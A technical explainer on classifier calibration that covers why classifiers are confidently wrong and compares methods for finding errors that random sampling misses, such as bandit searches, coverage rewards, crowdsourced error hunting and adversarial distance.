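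### Good calibration and underconfidence

The classifiers in these studies often made more high-confidence errors than their probabilities implied, but this was far from universal. Jev's medical answers with probabilities of 0.90 or above were almost exactly as accurate as predicted. After isotonic regression, XGBoost assigned a probability of 1 to its predictions for 5,066 handwritten digits, and all of them were correct, which supports an error rate below 0.06% for such predictions. In an earlier benchmark, Jev's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of only 0.028 on multiple-choice questions.

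Nine of the 15 raw XGBoost results also showed no excess beyond one standard deviation, but a low CSR is weak evidence of calibration when many predictions are close to 1. On the phishing data, the standard deviation was 10.2, so even a CSR of 11 would not have counted as an excess.

Some classifiers err in the other direction. After Platt scaling, XGBoost's CSR was more than three standard deviations *below* 1 on seven of the 15 datasets. Chance would produce about 0.02 such results. The seven were:

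| Dataset | CSR after Platt scaling | Standard deviations below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity levels | 0.18 | 3.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.57 | 5.8 |
| Forest cover type | 0.63 | 16.4 |
| Android app permissions | 0.65 | 3.4 |
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.92 | 6.0 |
| Higgs boson | 0.95 | 3.2 |

Martin-Maroto and colleagues describe Platt scaling as the safest of the three versions, which is true if safety means avoiding overconfidence. Their separate test based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, showed underconfidence on four of these seven datasets: obesity levels, digits, forest cover and CIFAR-10. For the digits, Platt scaling worsened probabilities that had been good. The share of predictions with demonstrably inaccurate confidence, according to another statistical test in the study, rose from 7% to 95%, but the ECE rose from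 0.0025 to 0.0095, which most readers would still consider excellent.

Underconfidence costs money when it blocks actions that are worth taking. Suppose the bank's classifier gives 1,000 frozen payments a confidence of 0.985, but 99.5% of them are legitimate. Releasing them all would earn $500 on average, but the bank's threshold is 0.99, so it leaves them frozen. The bank can't find this loss by reviewing wrong releases, because it never released these payments.

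Underconfidence can't cost more than the $1 fee per case, however, so it is usually less expensive than overconfidence of the same size. But it can affect far more cases. If a recalibration method never assigns a confidence above 0.985, a bank with a threshold of 0.99 will never release a payment automatically, and the classifier will be worthless to the bank however accurate it is.

A finding of underconfidence should be checked on new data, just like a finding of overconfidence. Li and colleagues used a small set of RewardBench pairs to fit a correction to Jev's probabilities, and the best fit raised the confidences, suggesting that Jev was underconfident. On 1,340 other pairs, the same correction increased the log loss from 0.192 to 0.216. Anyone who accepted more judgments because of the first result would have been relying on confidences that were less accurate than the originals.

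### The studies compared

The allowance in the last column is the number of errors that the stated confidences imply. "Undetermined" means the error rate is too low to prove overconfidence without the mean confidence.

| Study | Classifier and data | Confidence level | Errors found | More than the confidence allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Hoiem | Gender in photographs, unfamiliar age group | 0.99 | 12 times the rate for familiar ages | Undetermined from the ratio alone |
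| Martin-Maroto and colleagues | XGBoost, 15 datasets, raw | All levels, weighted (CSR) | Above 1 by more than 1 standard deviation on 6 datasets, by more than 3 on 2 | Yes on 2, probably on some of the other 4 |
| Martin-Maroto and colleagues | The same, after isotonic regression | All levels, weighted (CSR) | 11 and 10 datasets | Yes on 10, because of one to five errors each at claimed certainty |
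| Martin-Maroto and colleagues | The same, after Platt scaling | All levels, weighted (CSR) | 3 and 0 datasets | No clear excess, and underconfidence on 7 |
| Freyer and colleagues | Jev, medical questions | 0.90 or above | 15 of 877 (1.71%) | No, about 16 allowed |
| Freyer and colleagues | Solar Decide, medical questions | 0.90 or above | 110 of 1,017 (10.82%) | Yes, about 21 allowed |
| Freyer and colleagues | Solar Decide Flash, medical questions | 0.90 or above | 96 of 752 (12.77%) | Yes, at most 75 allowed |
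| Freyer and colleagues | Ten other decision models, medical questions | 0.90 or above | 1.85% to 11.48% | Undetermined, likely for the highest rates |
| Li and colleagues | Jev, RewardBench | 0.90 or above | 24 of 1,155 (2.1%) | Undetermined |
| Li and colleagues | Jev, JudgeBench | 0.90 or above | 9 of 138 (6.5%) | Undetermined |
| Li and colleagues | Jev, HaluEval | 0.90 or above | 171 of 2,491 (6.9%) | Undetermined, many of the labels are wrong |
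| Li and colleagues | Jev, prose without a reference text | All levels, mean 0.91 | 93 of 200 (46.5%) | Yes, about 18 allowed |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna, hallucinations | 0.90 or above | 23%, containing 47% of its errors | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-6 Sol, hallucinations | 0.90 or above | At least about 12%, containing 69% of its errors | Probably |
| Liu and colleagues | Four other decision models, hallucinations | 0.90 or above | 10% to 30% of each model's errors | Undetermined at this level, mild overconfidence overall |
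| Duan and colleagues | 25 configurations, 36 datasets | All levels (ECE) | Average gap from 0.015 to 0.253 | Undetermined, since ECE does not show direction |

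## Why classifiers are confidently wrong

On the medical questions, Solar Decide made 110 confident errors, while its probabilities implied about 21. The excess could have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Researchers have traced confident errors to training that enlarges the scores, gaps in the training data, inputs very different from that data and, in typed decision models, the names of the options. Wrong test labels can also make correct answers look like confident errors.

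### Scores that keep growing

Training adjusts a neural classifier's weights, the numbers that turn an input into scores, to reduce log loss on the training examples. It can do this by getting more examples right or by enlarging the scores of examples that are already right. Doubling raw scores of 5, 0 and −1 to 10, 0 and −2 leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises its confidence from 0.991 to 0.99995. This reduces the log loss from 0.009 to 0.00005 if the prediction is right, but increases it from 5 to 10 if the second class is correct.

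Once a classifier gets every training example right, training can keep increasing its scores, because large scores are penalized only on examples it gets wrong. The classifier still gets some new cases wrong, and it is now more confident in those predictions too.

The best-known evidence comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared an early 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The early network's mean confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its mean confidence was well above its accuracy. In one training run, test error and log loss both fell when the researchers reduced the training step size. The log loss then rose while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Deeper and wider networks were also worse calibrated, as were networks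 trained with a weaker penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that any of these factors caused the overconfidence.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that the mechanism works in a simpler setting, a linear classifier with more weights than training examples, trained on data too noisy to predict perfectly. Such a classifier can still fit its training examples perfectly, and continued training then makes the weights grow without limit. This growth doesn't affect the error rate, which depends only on the weights' proportions, but it makes the probabilities badly calibrated. If training stops at the right time, the probabilities approach the true ones as the data increase. In the proof, however, the right time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice.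 *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) shows that stopping early can also lower the error rate when some training labels are wrong.

A model's age is a poor guide to whether its confidences are too high, because later networks did not all follow the 2017 pattern. According to *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that more accurate networks were generally better calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner tested three newer networks on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and found them underconfident. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older network, the Vision Transformer. On medical images, a network's design predicted its calibration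 better than its generation did. But *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) reports systematic overconfidence in newer models that read images and state their confidence in words.

A developer can detect growing scores by plotting test log loss and test error during training. If the log loss rises while the error is flat or falling, the probabilities are getting worse. Someone who has only the finished classifier can divide all its scores by one number, a correction called temperature scaling. If this restores calibration on fresh test cases, both overall and within every large group, oversized scores are enough to explain the miscalibration.

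### Groups missing from the training data

Li and Hoiem found many confident errors on unfamiliar age groups. They attribute these errors to training, which penalizes bad predictions only where there are training examples, so the scores elsewhere can take almost any value.

*On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (Zhao, Chen and Oymak, 2020) contains an example small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a classifier sorts messages into billing and security using two numbers. The first is 1 for an ordinary payment question and −1 for an ordinary login problem, and the second is 0 for both. A few messages come from customers with stolen accounts. These messages mention both unknown charges and a changed password. Both of their numbers are 0.71, and their correct label is security.

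The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means billing, a negative one means security, and the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−|total|). Let R be the maximum length of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the training data contain no stolen accounts, the second weight has no effect on the training loss, so training sets the first weight to R and the second to 0. (The full version also has a constant term, which is 0 when payment questions and login problems are equally common.) A payment question then gets a total of R and a login problem gets −R, so both are classified correctly. A stolen account gets 0.71 × R, which is also positive, so the classifier sends it to billing.

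| Length of the weights, R | Confidence on ordinary messages (right) | Confidence on stolen accounts (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.972 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9992 |

Larger weights reduce the loss on ordinary messages, but they also make the classifier more confident in its error on stolen accounts, about which it has learned nothing. A linear classifier could sort all three kinds of message correctly if its training data included some examples of stolen accounts. With R = 10, weights of 3.3 and −9.4 give a stolen account a total of about −4.3, so the classifier labels it security with a confidence of 0.987.

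Random testing is unlikely to reveal the gap. In Zhao and colleagues' construction, a company with 1,000 training messages would receive one message about a stolen account in every 20,000. There is a 95% chance that the training data contain no such messages. There is the same chance that a random test of 1,000 messages contains none, in which case the classifier would show perfect accuracy. If the company received 100,000 messages a month, the classifier would still send about five messages about stolen accounts to billing each month.

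A classifier can also be overconfident on groups that are present but scarce in its training data. Zhao and colleagues removed 90% of the training images for half of the classes in CIFAR-100. On test images from those classes, a network trained on the remaining images had a mean confidence of 0.728 but an accuracy of only 0.396. On the other classes, its mean confidence was 0.909 and its accuracy was 0.841.

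These figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence, because the researchers grouped the images by their true class. Grouping predictions that way can make even a calibrated classifier look overconfident. Suppose 100 messages have identical wording, 90 belong to billing and 10 to security, and the classifier labels all of them billing with 0.90 confidence. It is calibrated across the 100 messages, but its accuracy on the 10 security messages is zero. A company looking for missing groups should therefore group its test cases by something available before the true class is known, such as the language, the product or the predicted class.

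When a group is missing from the training data, the gap between confidence and accuracy is large for that group and small elsewhere. A single correction for all cases can't remove both gaps. When Zhao and colleagues reduced half of the classes to 5% of their training images, temperature scaling improved calibration for the large classes and worsened it for the small ones. The most direct test for a missing group is to label some cases from the suspected group, add them to the training data and see whether the errors on other cases from that group disappear.

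### Inputs far from the training data

An input can also have values unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the bank trained its classifier on payment amounts in dollars, and a partner starts sending them in cents. A $5,000 payment now arrives as 500,000. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in a common type of network, confidence tends towards 1 as inputs get further from the training data.

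The proof covers networks whose units leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger factors eventually enters a region and stays there, and each score then changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rates in that region, the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit, and softmax gives the top class a probability close to 1.

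Suppose that in the outermost region the score for "legitimate" rises by 0.5 per unit of distance and the score for "fraudulent" by 0.3. At a distance of 10 the gap between them is 2, which gives a confidence of 0.88. At a distance of 50 the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. If all the scores are halved, the classifier still reaches 0.99995, but at a distance of 100. A rule that rejects low-confidence predictions would not catch these distant inputs.

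The result depends on the type of classifier. Hein and colleagues also studied networks whose scores are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, all the scores approach 0, so the probabilities become nearly equal. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes overconfidence mainly to using a single set of weights, when many other sets would fit the training data about as well and might give different predictions for a distant input.

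The theorem also implies little about moderately unusual inputs. It applies when inputs can grow without limit, whereas pixel brightness has a maximum. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, roughly the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. This drift would usually lower confidence.

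Confidence can still fall less than accuracy does. Hekler and colleagues tested their six networks on 97 altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet and found that distribution shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy. On one newly collected set, the shift raised the older networks' ECE by 0.016 to 0.051 but lowered the newer networks' ECE by 0.022 to 0.037, because it offset their underconfidence. Corrections fitted to ordinary photographs could make calibration worse. On the most heavily distorted images, temperature scaling raised one newer network's ECE by 0.034.

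To check for this cause, a company can compare each input with the training data, for example by recording the range of every numeric field and measuring the distance to the nearest training examples. The errors will then be concentrated among inputs outside the usual range, often starting on the day a data source changed. The stolen-account messages would pass such a range check, because their values of 0.71 are within the range of a normal message, at least for the first number. (The second number would give them away in that simple example, but real text has thousands of features and few messages are ordinary in all of them.)

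### Option names that override definitions

A typed decision model can be confidently wrong because of how the caller writes the request. Each option has a short label, such as "billing", and a definition, such as "invoices, payments and refunds". A company states its rule in the definition. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) reports October 2026 tests of whether models follow that rule.

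The researchers gave 833 questions from three public datasets to three versions of Laya and to VON, another model with published weights. Most questions asked whether a film review was favourable or whether one text followed from another. They first used the normal labels, then gave each class another class's label but kept its definition correct. For example, a favourable review now belonged under an option named "negative" whose definition described favourable reviews. A model that follows the definitions should do equally well both times.

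The confidences were tested with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two wrong ones have 0.80 and 0.50. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means some threshold separates all correct answers from all errors, and 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. Below 0.5, errors tend to have higher confidence than correct answers. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't show whether a classifier is calibrated.

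| Model | Accuracy, normal labels | Accuracy, misleading labels | AUROC, normal labels | AUROC, misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, typed-decision version | 0.849 | 0.136 | 0.812 | 0.243 |
| Laya, standard version | 0.867 | 0.124 | 0.824 | 0.194 |
| Laya, multilingual version | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.729 | 0.287 |
| VON | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.806 | 0.806 |

(The confidence here is the separate field that these models return, not the top probability. For questions with two options, which were 777 of the 833, both put the answers in the same order.)

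With misleading labels, all three versions of Laya were mostly wrong, and their most confident answers were wrong more often than their least confident ones. If a model ignored the definitions completely, every answer to a two-option question would switch between right and wrong but keep its confidence. For the typed-decision version, that would give an accuracy of 0.151 and an AUROC of 0.188, close to the measured 0.136 and 0.243. Software that accepted the most confident answers would have accepted mainly errors and sent a larger share of the correct answers to review. Average confidence gave little warning because it fell only from 0.40 to 0.34.

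The researchers traced the problem to one expression in the code. Laya puts the label before the definition in its input, while VON leaves the label out. Without changing either model's weights, the researchers removed the label from Laya's input, and accuracy with misleading labels rose from 0.136 to 0.807. Adding the label to VON's input lowered its accuracy from 0.851 to 0.228.

Ordinary labels can also reduce accuracy. Azizi and colleagues generated support tickets with routing rules that appeared only in the definitions. The typed-decision version of Laya was right 74.2% of the time when the options were called "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were called "A" and "B". The researchers did not report whether confidence was also misleading in this test.

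They did not test Jev, but *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did. On 1,200 yes/no questions, swapping the two definitions between "yes" and "no" changed which definition Jev chose in 32.5% of cases, compared with 76.9% for Laya. With the names "0" and "1", the swap changed only 2.1% of Jev's choices and 6.5% of Laya's. Jev's choices thus depend less on option names than Laya's do, but still considerably. The paper also reports that Jev's AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, but AUC measures how well the scores separate the two classes, not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

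VON has a related weakness that leaving out the labels doesn't fix. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, all four models returned almost the same probabilities as before, so most of their right answers became wrong. VON's accuracy fell from 0.738 to 0.263.

A caller can test for label dependence without knowing any correct answers. Azizi and colleagues suggest asking the same question twice with different labels and the same definitions, then comparing the probabilities. If the probabilities differ more than they do between identical requests, the labels are affecting the decision. Neutral labels help when the definitions contain the whole rule, but on the public datasets they reduced the typed-decision version's accuracy from 84.9% to 79.7% because the normal labels were informative. If the labels have to stay, the company can review the cases where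 the two answers disagree. On the generated tickets, this sent 19% of cases to review, and accuracy on the rest was 89.2%.

### Apparent errors

Wrong test labels make correct predictions look like errors, so a classifier seems more overconfident than it is. A result from Zhao and colleagues shows that wrong training labels have the opposite effect. Suppose a simple classifier has unlimited training data and always chooses the right queue. It learns to assign a confidence of 0.98 if 2% of the training labels are wrong, and its measured accuracy is 98% if 2% of the test labels are wrong.

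| Wrong training labels | Wrong test labels | Confidence | Measured accuracy | The classifier appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | close to 1 | 98% | overconfident |
| 2% | None | 0.98 | 100% | underconfident |
| 2% | 2% | 0.98 | 98% | calibrated |

The classifier makes no real errors in any of these cases. The case in the last row is probably common, because companies often take training and test labels from the same source. Good calibration on such a test shows only that the classifier has learned how often the labels are wrong.

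Wrong test labels set a floor on the apparent error rate, so one sign of them is an error rate that stops falling as confidence rises. A missing group can produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two causes, someone has to relabel the disputed cases without seeing the original label or the prediction. Azizi and colleagues' support tickets don't need this check, because a program computed the correct answers from the facts it had used to write each ticket.

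Relabelling doesn't always show whether a prediction was wrong, because experts sometimes disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual recalibration methods assume one correct label per case. If six of ten doctors would choose one diagnosis and four another, predicting the less popular one is not clearly an error. But a confidence of 0.99 in either diagnosis is too high as a forecast of what the next doctor will say.

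### Telling the causes apart

It makes sense to recheck the labels first, because the label may be wrong and the prediction right. An error can also have several causes. In the stolen-account example, the missing group made the prediction wrong and the growing weights made it confident.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong test labels | Experts who see neither label nor prediction side with the classifier | Correct the labels and measure again |
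| Scores enlarged by training | Test log loss rises while test error doesn't, and confidence is too high in every group | Stop training earlier, penalize large weights or recalibrate |
| Group missing or scarce in training | Confidence far exceeds accuracy in one group and not in others | Collect and label cases from that group, and review them until the classifier has learned them |
| Input far from the training data | Errors concentrate among values or formats outside the training range | Check inputs before classifying them, or train for low confidence on distant inputs |
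| Option label overrides definition | Probabilities change when only the labels change | Use neutral labels with complete definitions, or leave the labels out of the model's input |
| Negation ignored | "Is it false that" leaves the probability almost unchanged | Rephrase the question positively |
| Ambiguous input | Experts disagree, or errors are no more frequent than the confidence implies | Get more information about the case or raise the acceptance threshold |

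## Searching for the errors a random test sample misses

If one accepted prediction in 1,000 is wrong, a person who checks accepted predictions at random will label 1,000 of them, on average, to find one error. A random sample of 1,000 will contain no errors 37% of the time. A single error is also little evidence of what caused it, and finding ten would take about 10,000 labels.

Rare classes make random checks even less productive. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), describe a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech, and the filter correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, it misses only one hateful page in every 20,000 pages overall. A random sample of 20,000 pages would contain, on average, that one missed page and about 1,000 harmless pages that the filter wrongly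 blocked.

The advertising firm still needs a random sample to estimate how often errors occur, but a targeted search can find enough examples to show what the errors have in common.

### The search problem

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the problem the form that most later work uses. The searcher starts with four things:

- unlabelled cases that the classifier assigned to one critical class, where a wrong prediction is expensive, with a confidence above a set level
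- the confidence of each prediction
- a budget, which limits the number of labels
- a person who can give the correct label for any case

The searcher picks a case, learns its label and uses the result to pick the next one. This doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data, so it also works for a hosted model.

A search can beat random checking only if errors cluster. Suppose a company has accepted 10,000 messages, 10 of them wrongly, and 8 of those errors are in a group of 200 messages about stolen accounts. The error rate in that group is 4%. If the company can find the group, which is the hard part, it needs to label about 25 messages to find an error, instead of about 1,000 when checking at random.

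### Paying people to fool the classifier

Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to submit web pages that a classifier would get wrong. Workers earned 1 cent for every five pages, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page the classifier misclassified, once a trusted person had confirmed the error. The bonus was proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Workers also earned a little for pages that the classifier got right with low confidence.

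Earlier versions of the game worked less well. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, workers mostly sent harmless pages it had flagged, because these were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. The researchers then created a separate task for each type of error.

Workers' submissions in the game contained a higher share of errors than a sample that took equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence, a method that itself finds more errors than purely random sampling. For a classifier of adult content, more than 25% of the workers' submissions were errors, compared with 16% of the sampled pages. For hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had called the page harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in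 the comparison sample were near misses.

These rates somewhat overstate the game's success. Workers could see the classifier's answer before submitting a page, so the rates leave out the pages they tried and discarded and the time they spent looking. But the errors they found did have a pattern. A new classifier trained on some of these errors did fairly well on the rest but poorly on the errors from the comparison sample, so the two methods were evidently finding different kinds of error.

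The payment rule gives workers little reason to look for the rarest errors. If the bonus is strictly proportional to confidence, an error at 0.90 earns 45 cents and one at 0.99 earns 49.5 cents, although a calibrated classifier makes errors at 0.99 a tenth as often.

### Groups of cases as slot machines

Lakkaraju and colleagues replaced the open-ended search with an algorithm that chooses cases from a fixed set, so people only have to label them. The algorithm first divides the accepted cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence. Each group has a description, such as "contains *charge* and *password*". A pattern-mining program proposes the descriptions, and the algorithm adds them one at a time until they cover every case, giving priority to short descriptions that cover many similar cases.

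The algorithm then faces what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. A gambler with several machines has to divide coins between trying out each machine and playing the one that has paid best so far. Here the machines are the groups, and an error is a win. The algorithm labels one random case from each group, and from then on it picks the group with the highest value of

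average reward so far + a bonus for uncertainty

The bonus is larger for groups with few labels. The reward is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, minus a fraction of the labelling cost. Labelling a case removes it from its group, which changes the group's error rate, so the algorithm gives older results less weight. If a group had 100 unlabelled cases after an earlier result and has 60 now, that result has a weight of 0.6.

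The researchers tested the method on four datasets and planted errors in three of them. They removed some subgroups of negative film reviews from one training set, and did the same with a set of subjective and factual sentences. For the third, they trained classifiers only on pictures of black dogs and non-black cats. For the fourth, they trained on Amazon reviews of electronics and searched for errors on reviews of books. They counted every error above 0.65 confidence and allowed the search to label 20% of the accepted cases.

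On the pictures, the method came closer to the reward from always choosing the best group than random sampling, lowest-confidence sampling or two searches for cases unlike the training data did. It soon had every picture labeled in a group of white chihuahuas, which the classifier mistook for cats, and had few white cats labeled. The published results are curves of this shortfall in reward, so they don't show how many labels the method would save a company.

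The bandit would probably save fewer labels where errors are rare. Suppose the 10,000 messages form 50 groups of 200. The first round labels one message from each group and has a 4% chance of finding an error in the stolen-account group. A 95% chance requires labeling 62 of that group's messages, which means about 3,100 labels across all 50 groups because nothing yet points to that one. The bandit can't start saving labels until it finds a first error, which was easier in the experiments because they used planted gaps and a cut-off of 0.65.

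### Rewarding different kinds of error

A search that earns the same reward for every error has good reason to stay where it found the first one. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, looked at the first five errors that the best possible bandit policy found among pictures of cats and dogs. Most were tabby cats near a cage. They proposed rewarding coverage instead:

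coverage = sum over all accepted cases of (confidence × similarity to the most similar error found)

Suppose an accepted message has a confidence of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.80 to the closest error found so far. Finding a new error with a similarity of 0.85 to the message adds only 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.045 for this message. If the closest known error had a similarity of 0.10, the new error would add 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.10) = 0.675.

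At each step, the algorithm multiplies each case's estimated probability of being an error by the coverage it would add, then selects the case with the highest product for labeling. This estimate starts from the classifier's confidence and moves towards the observed error rate in the case's cluster as labels come in.

Bansal and Weld rebuilt the four datasets, this time leaving black cats out of the training pictures. For the film reviews and sentences, they removed one group of similar training texts, identified with a decision tree. Their search achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than the bandit and beat lowest-confidence sampling on every dataset. It reached 48% to 74% of the coverage of a similar search given all the errors in advance.

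Karsten Maurer and Walter Bennette got the opposite result on the same data. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, they repeated the comparison on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 cases from each dataset, with 100 labels per search. Lowest-confidence sampling achieved more coverage than the coverage search on all four datasets. They attribute this to the coverage measure, which gives a higher score for errors close to confident predictions, even if the classifier was unsure about the errors themselves. Low-confidence errors are easy to find, and some of them are close to confident predictions.

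### Contradicting the classifier's rules

In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) first approximate the classifier's confident predictions with short rules, such as "a review that contains *best* and not *bad* is positive". A paid worker then sees a review that fits a rule. If the classifier has misclassified it, the worker reports the error. Otherwise, the worker tries to edit the review so that its true class changes but the rule still applies. For example, "The best film of the year" might become "The best part was the exit". A bandit algorithm selects which rule to show next.

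The test used film reviews, Amazon food reviews and text messages that might be spam. The researchers planted errors by grouping the training texts into clusters and discarding one. Their method beat Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit by 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5%, measured by errors found minus the cost of the work. The researchers give no figures for random or lowest-confidence sampling. Showing workers a rule helped greatly on two of the datasets but not on the film reviews, where the rules matched the classifier's behaviour less well. Choosing rules at random worked about as well as using the bandit.

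The comparison favours the workers, because they could write new messages that the classifier would get wrong, while the older algorithm had to find errors among existing messages. An invented message can expose a real weakness, but it doesn't show how often customers write anything like it.

Editing a photograph is also much harder than editing a sentence. Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), therefore used an algorithm to compare human descriptions of pictures with the features a classifier computes. If a picture resembles one group of pictures by its description but a different group by its features, the classifier's confident prediction is suspect. The researchers label the most suspect pictures, add them to the training data and repeat the process. They report that this found confident errors and made the classifier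 less confident in the errors that remained. However, the method needs a description of every picture it searches, and writing these may take more work than labelling all the pictures. The errors in the test also weren't rare, because the first training set omitted three of the six kinds of object.

### Errors beyond the expected number

Maurer and Bennette were also the first to raise the earlier objection that a search reveals no fault in the model if it finds errors only at the rate the model's confidence implies. Suppose one search labels 100 predictions made with 0.68 confidence and finds 32 errors, while another labels 100 made with 0.99 confidence and finds 5. The first search finds more errors, but its Standardized Discovery Ratio is only 1, while the second's is 5.

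Maurer and Bennette proposed this ratio as a correction. To guide a search towards excess errors, they also changed the reward for an error at confidence c to ln(1/(1 − c)) and subtracted the average distance from each case to the nearest error found, which favours a more spread-out search. A simple statistical model, refitted after each label, estimates which cases are likely to be misclassified.

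In tests on the same four datasets, this search did about as well as the others on the two where the classifier was most overconfident at confidences just above 0.65. On the other two, where overconfidence peaked at higher confidences, it usually achieved the best ratio. For cats and dogs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and lowest-confidence sampling.

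The new reward only partly answers the objection, because a calibrated classifier still offers more of it at low confidence:

| Confidence | Reward for an error | Average reward per label if the classifier is calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.05 |

Using the Calibrated Size Ratio's weight, 1/(1 − c), as the reward would remove this bias, but the search would then depend heavily on a few rare finds.

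When a search looks at many groups, one of them can have a high ratio by chance. Suppose a calibrated classifier has 50 groups of 20 predictions, all at 0.95 confidence. Each group should contain one error on average, but there is a 55% chance that at least one group contains four or more. To confirm that a group is a real problem, someone has to label a fresh random sample from it.

The objection concerns what errors reveal about the confidences, not whether the errors matter. A fraud that calibration permits still costs the bank $99.

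### Predictions that a small change would flip

Bennette and colleagues found a way to look for excess errors before anyone has labelled a case. For each confident prediction on an image, they measure how much the image has to change before the classifier predicts another class. If a prediction flips more easily than others with the same confidence, the confidence may be too high. The procedure has four steps:

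1. Start from a noisy version of the image that the classifier puts in another class, and move it towards the original in small random steps without letting the prediction change back.
2. Calculate the average difference per pixel between the result and the original.
3. Fit a curve that gives the usual difference at each level of confidence, and subtract this from the image's own difference. The result is the adversarial distance.
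4. Label the images with the lowest adversarial distances.

The first step requires a series of classifier predictions for every image but no human labels. Before the tests, the researchers applied temperature scaling to each classifier so that the search would not only rediscover poor calibration on ordinary data. They ran each search 1,000 times, with a limit of 50 labels for 2,000 images.

In *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) extended the method to other numerical data. They trained a neural network to imitate the classifier's confidence and used the network to work out which way to move each input. They ran each search 100 times, with a limit of 50 labels for 250 cases. The table gives the ratio of errors found to errors expected in both studies.

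| Data | Planted cause of errors | Adversarial-distance search | Other searches, including random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | No black cats in training | 4 after 20 labels, above 2 after 50 | About 1 |
| Faces | Training in colour, test in grey | Highest of all searches | Nearly 2 |
| Footwear | Training for 75 rounds when 25 were enough | Highest of all searches | About 1 |
| Subjective and factual sentences | Fewer factual sentences in training | About 1 | Below 1 |
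| Speech sounds | One class had only positive values of one feature in training | About 2 | About 1, but Maurer and Bennette's search later reached 2 |
| Yeast | Training examples chosen by the values of two features | Well above 1 | Above 1, but lower |

The result for cats and dogs is the most interesting because that classifier was close to calibrated overall, so adversarial distance must contain information about errors that the confidence lacks. Most of the first six errors found showed dogs with light fur or on a light background, which pointed to the bias in the training data. The subjective sentences are a useful control because the classifier was barely overconfident on them, and the search did not produce a high ratio there.

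In the image tests, lowest-confidence sampling still found more errors in total, as expected. All the searches covered the image data about equally widely, so the bandit's tendency to return near-duplicates may matter less than Bansal and Weld feared. The advantage of adversarial distance usually shrank as the number of labels grew, while Maurer and Bennette's search could take many labels to find a first error but then improved quickly. The 2021 study suggests using adversarial distance to find the first few errors and then switching methods.

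### Current models

It is not yet known whether these results hold for current models. The experiments used decision trees, logistic regression, support vector machines and fairly small image networks, mostly with planted errors far more common than one in 1,000. Recent work has studied related problems instead.

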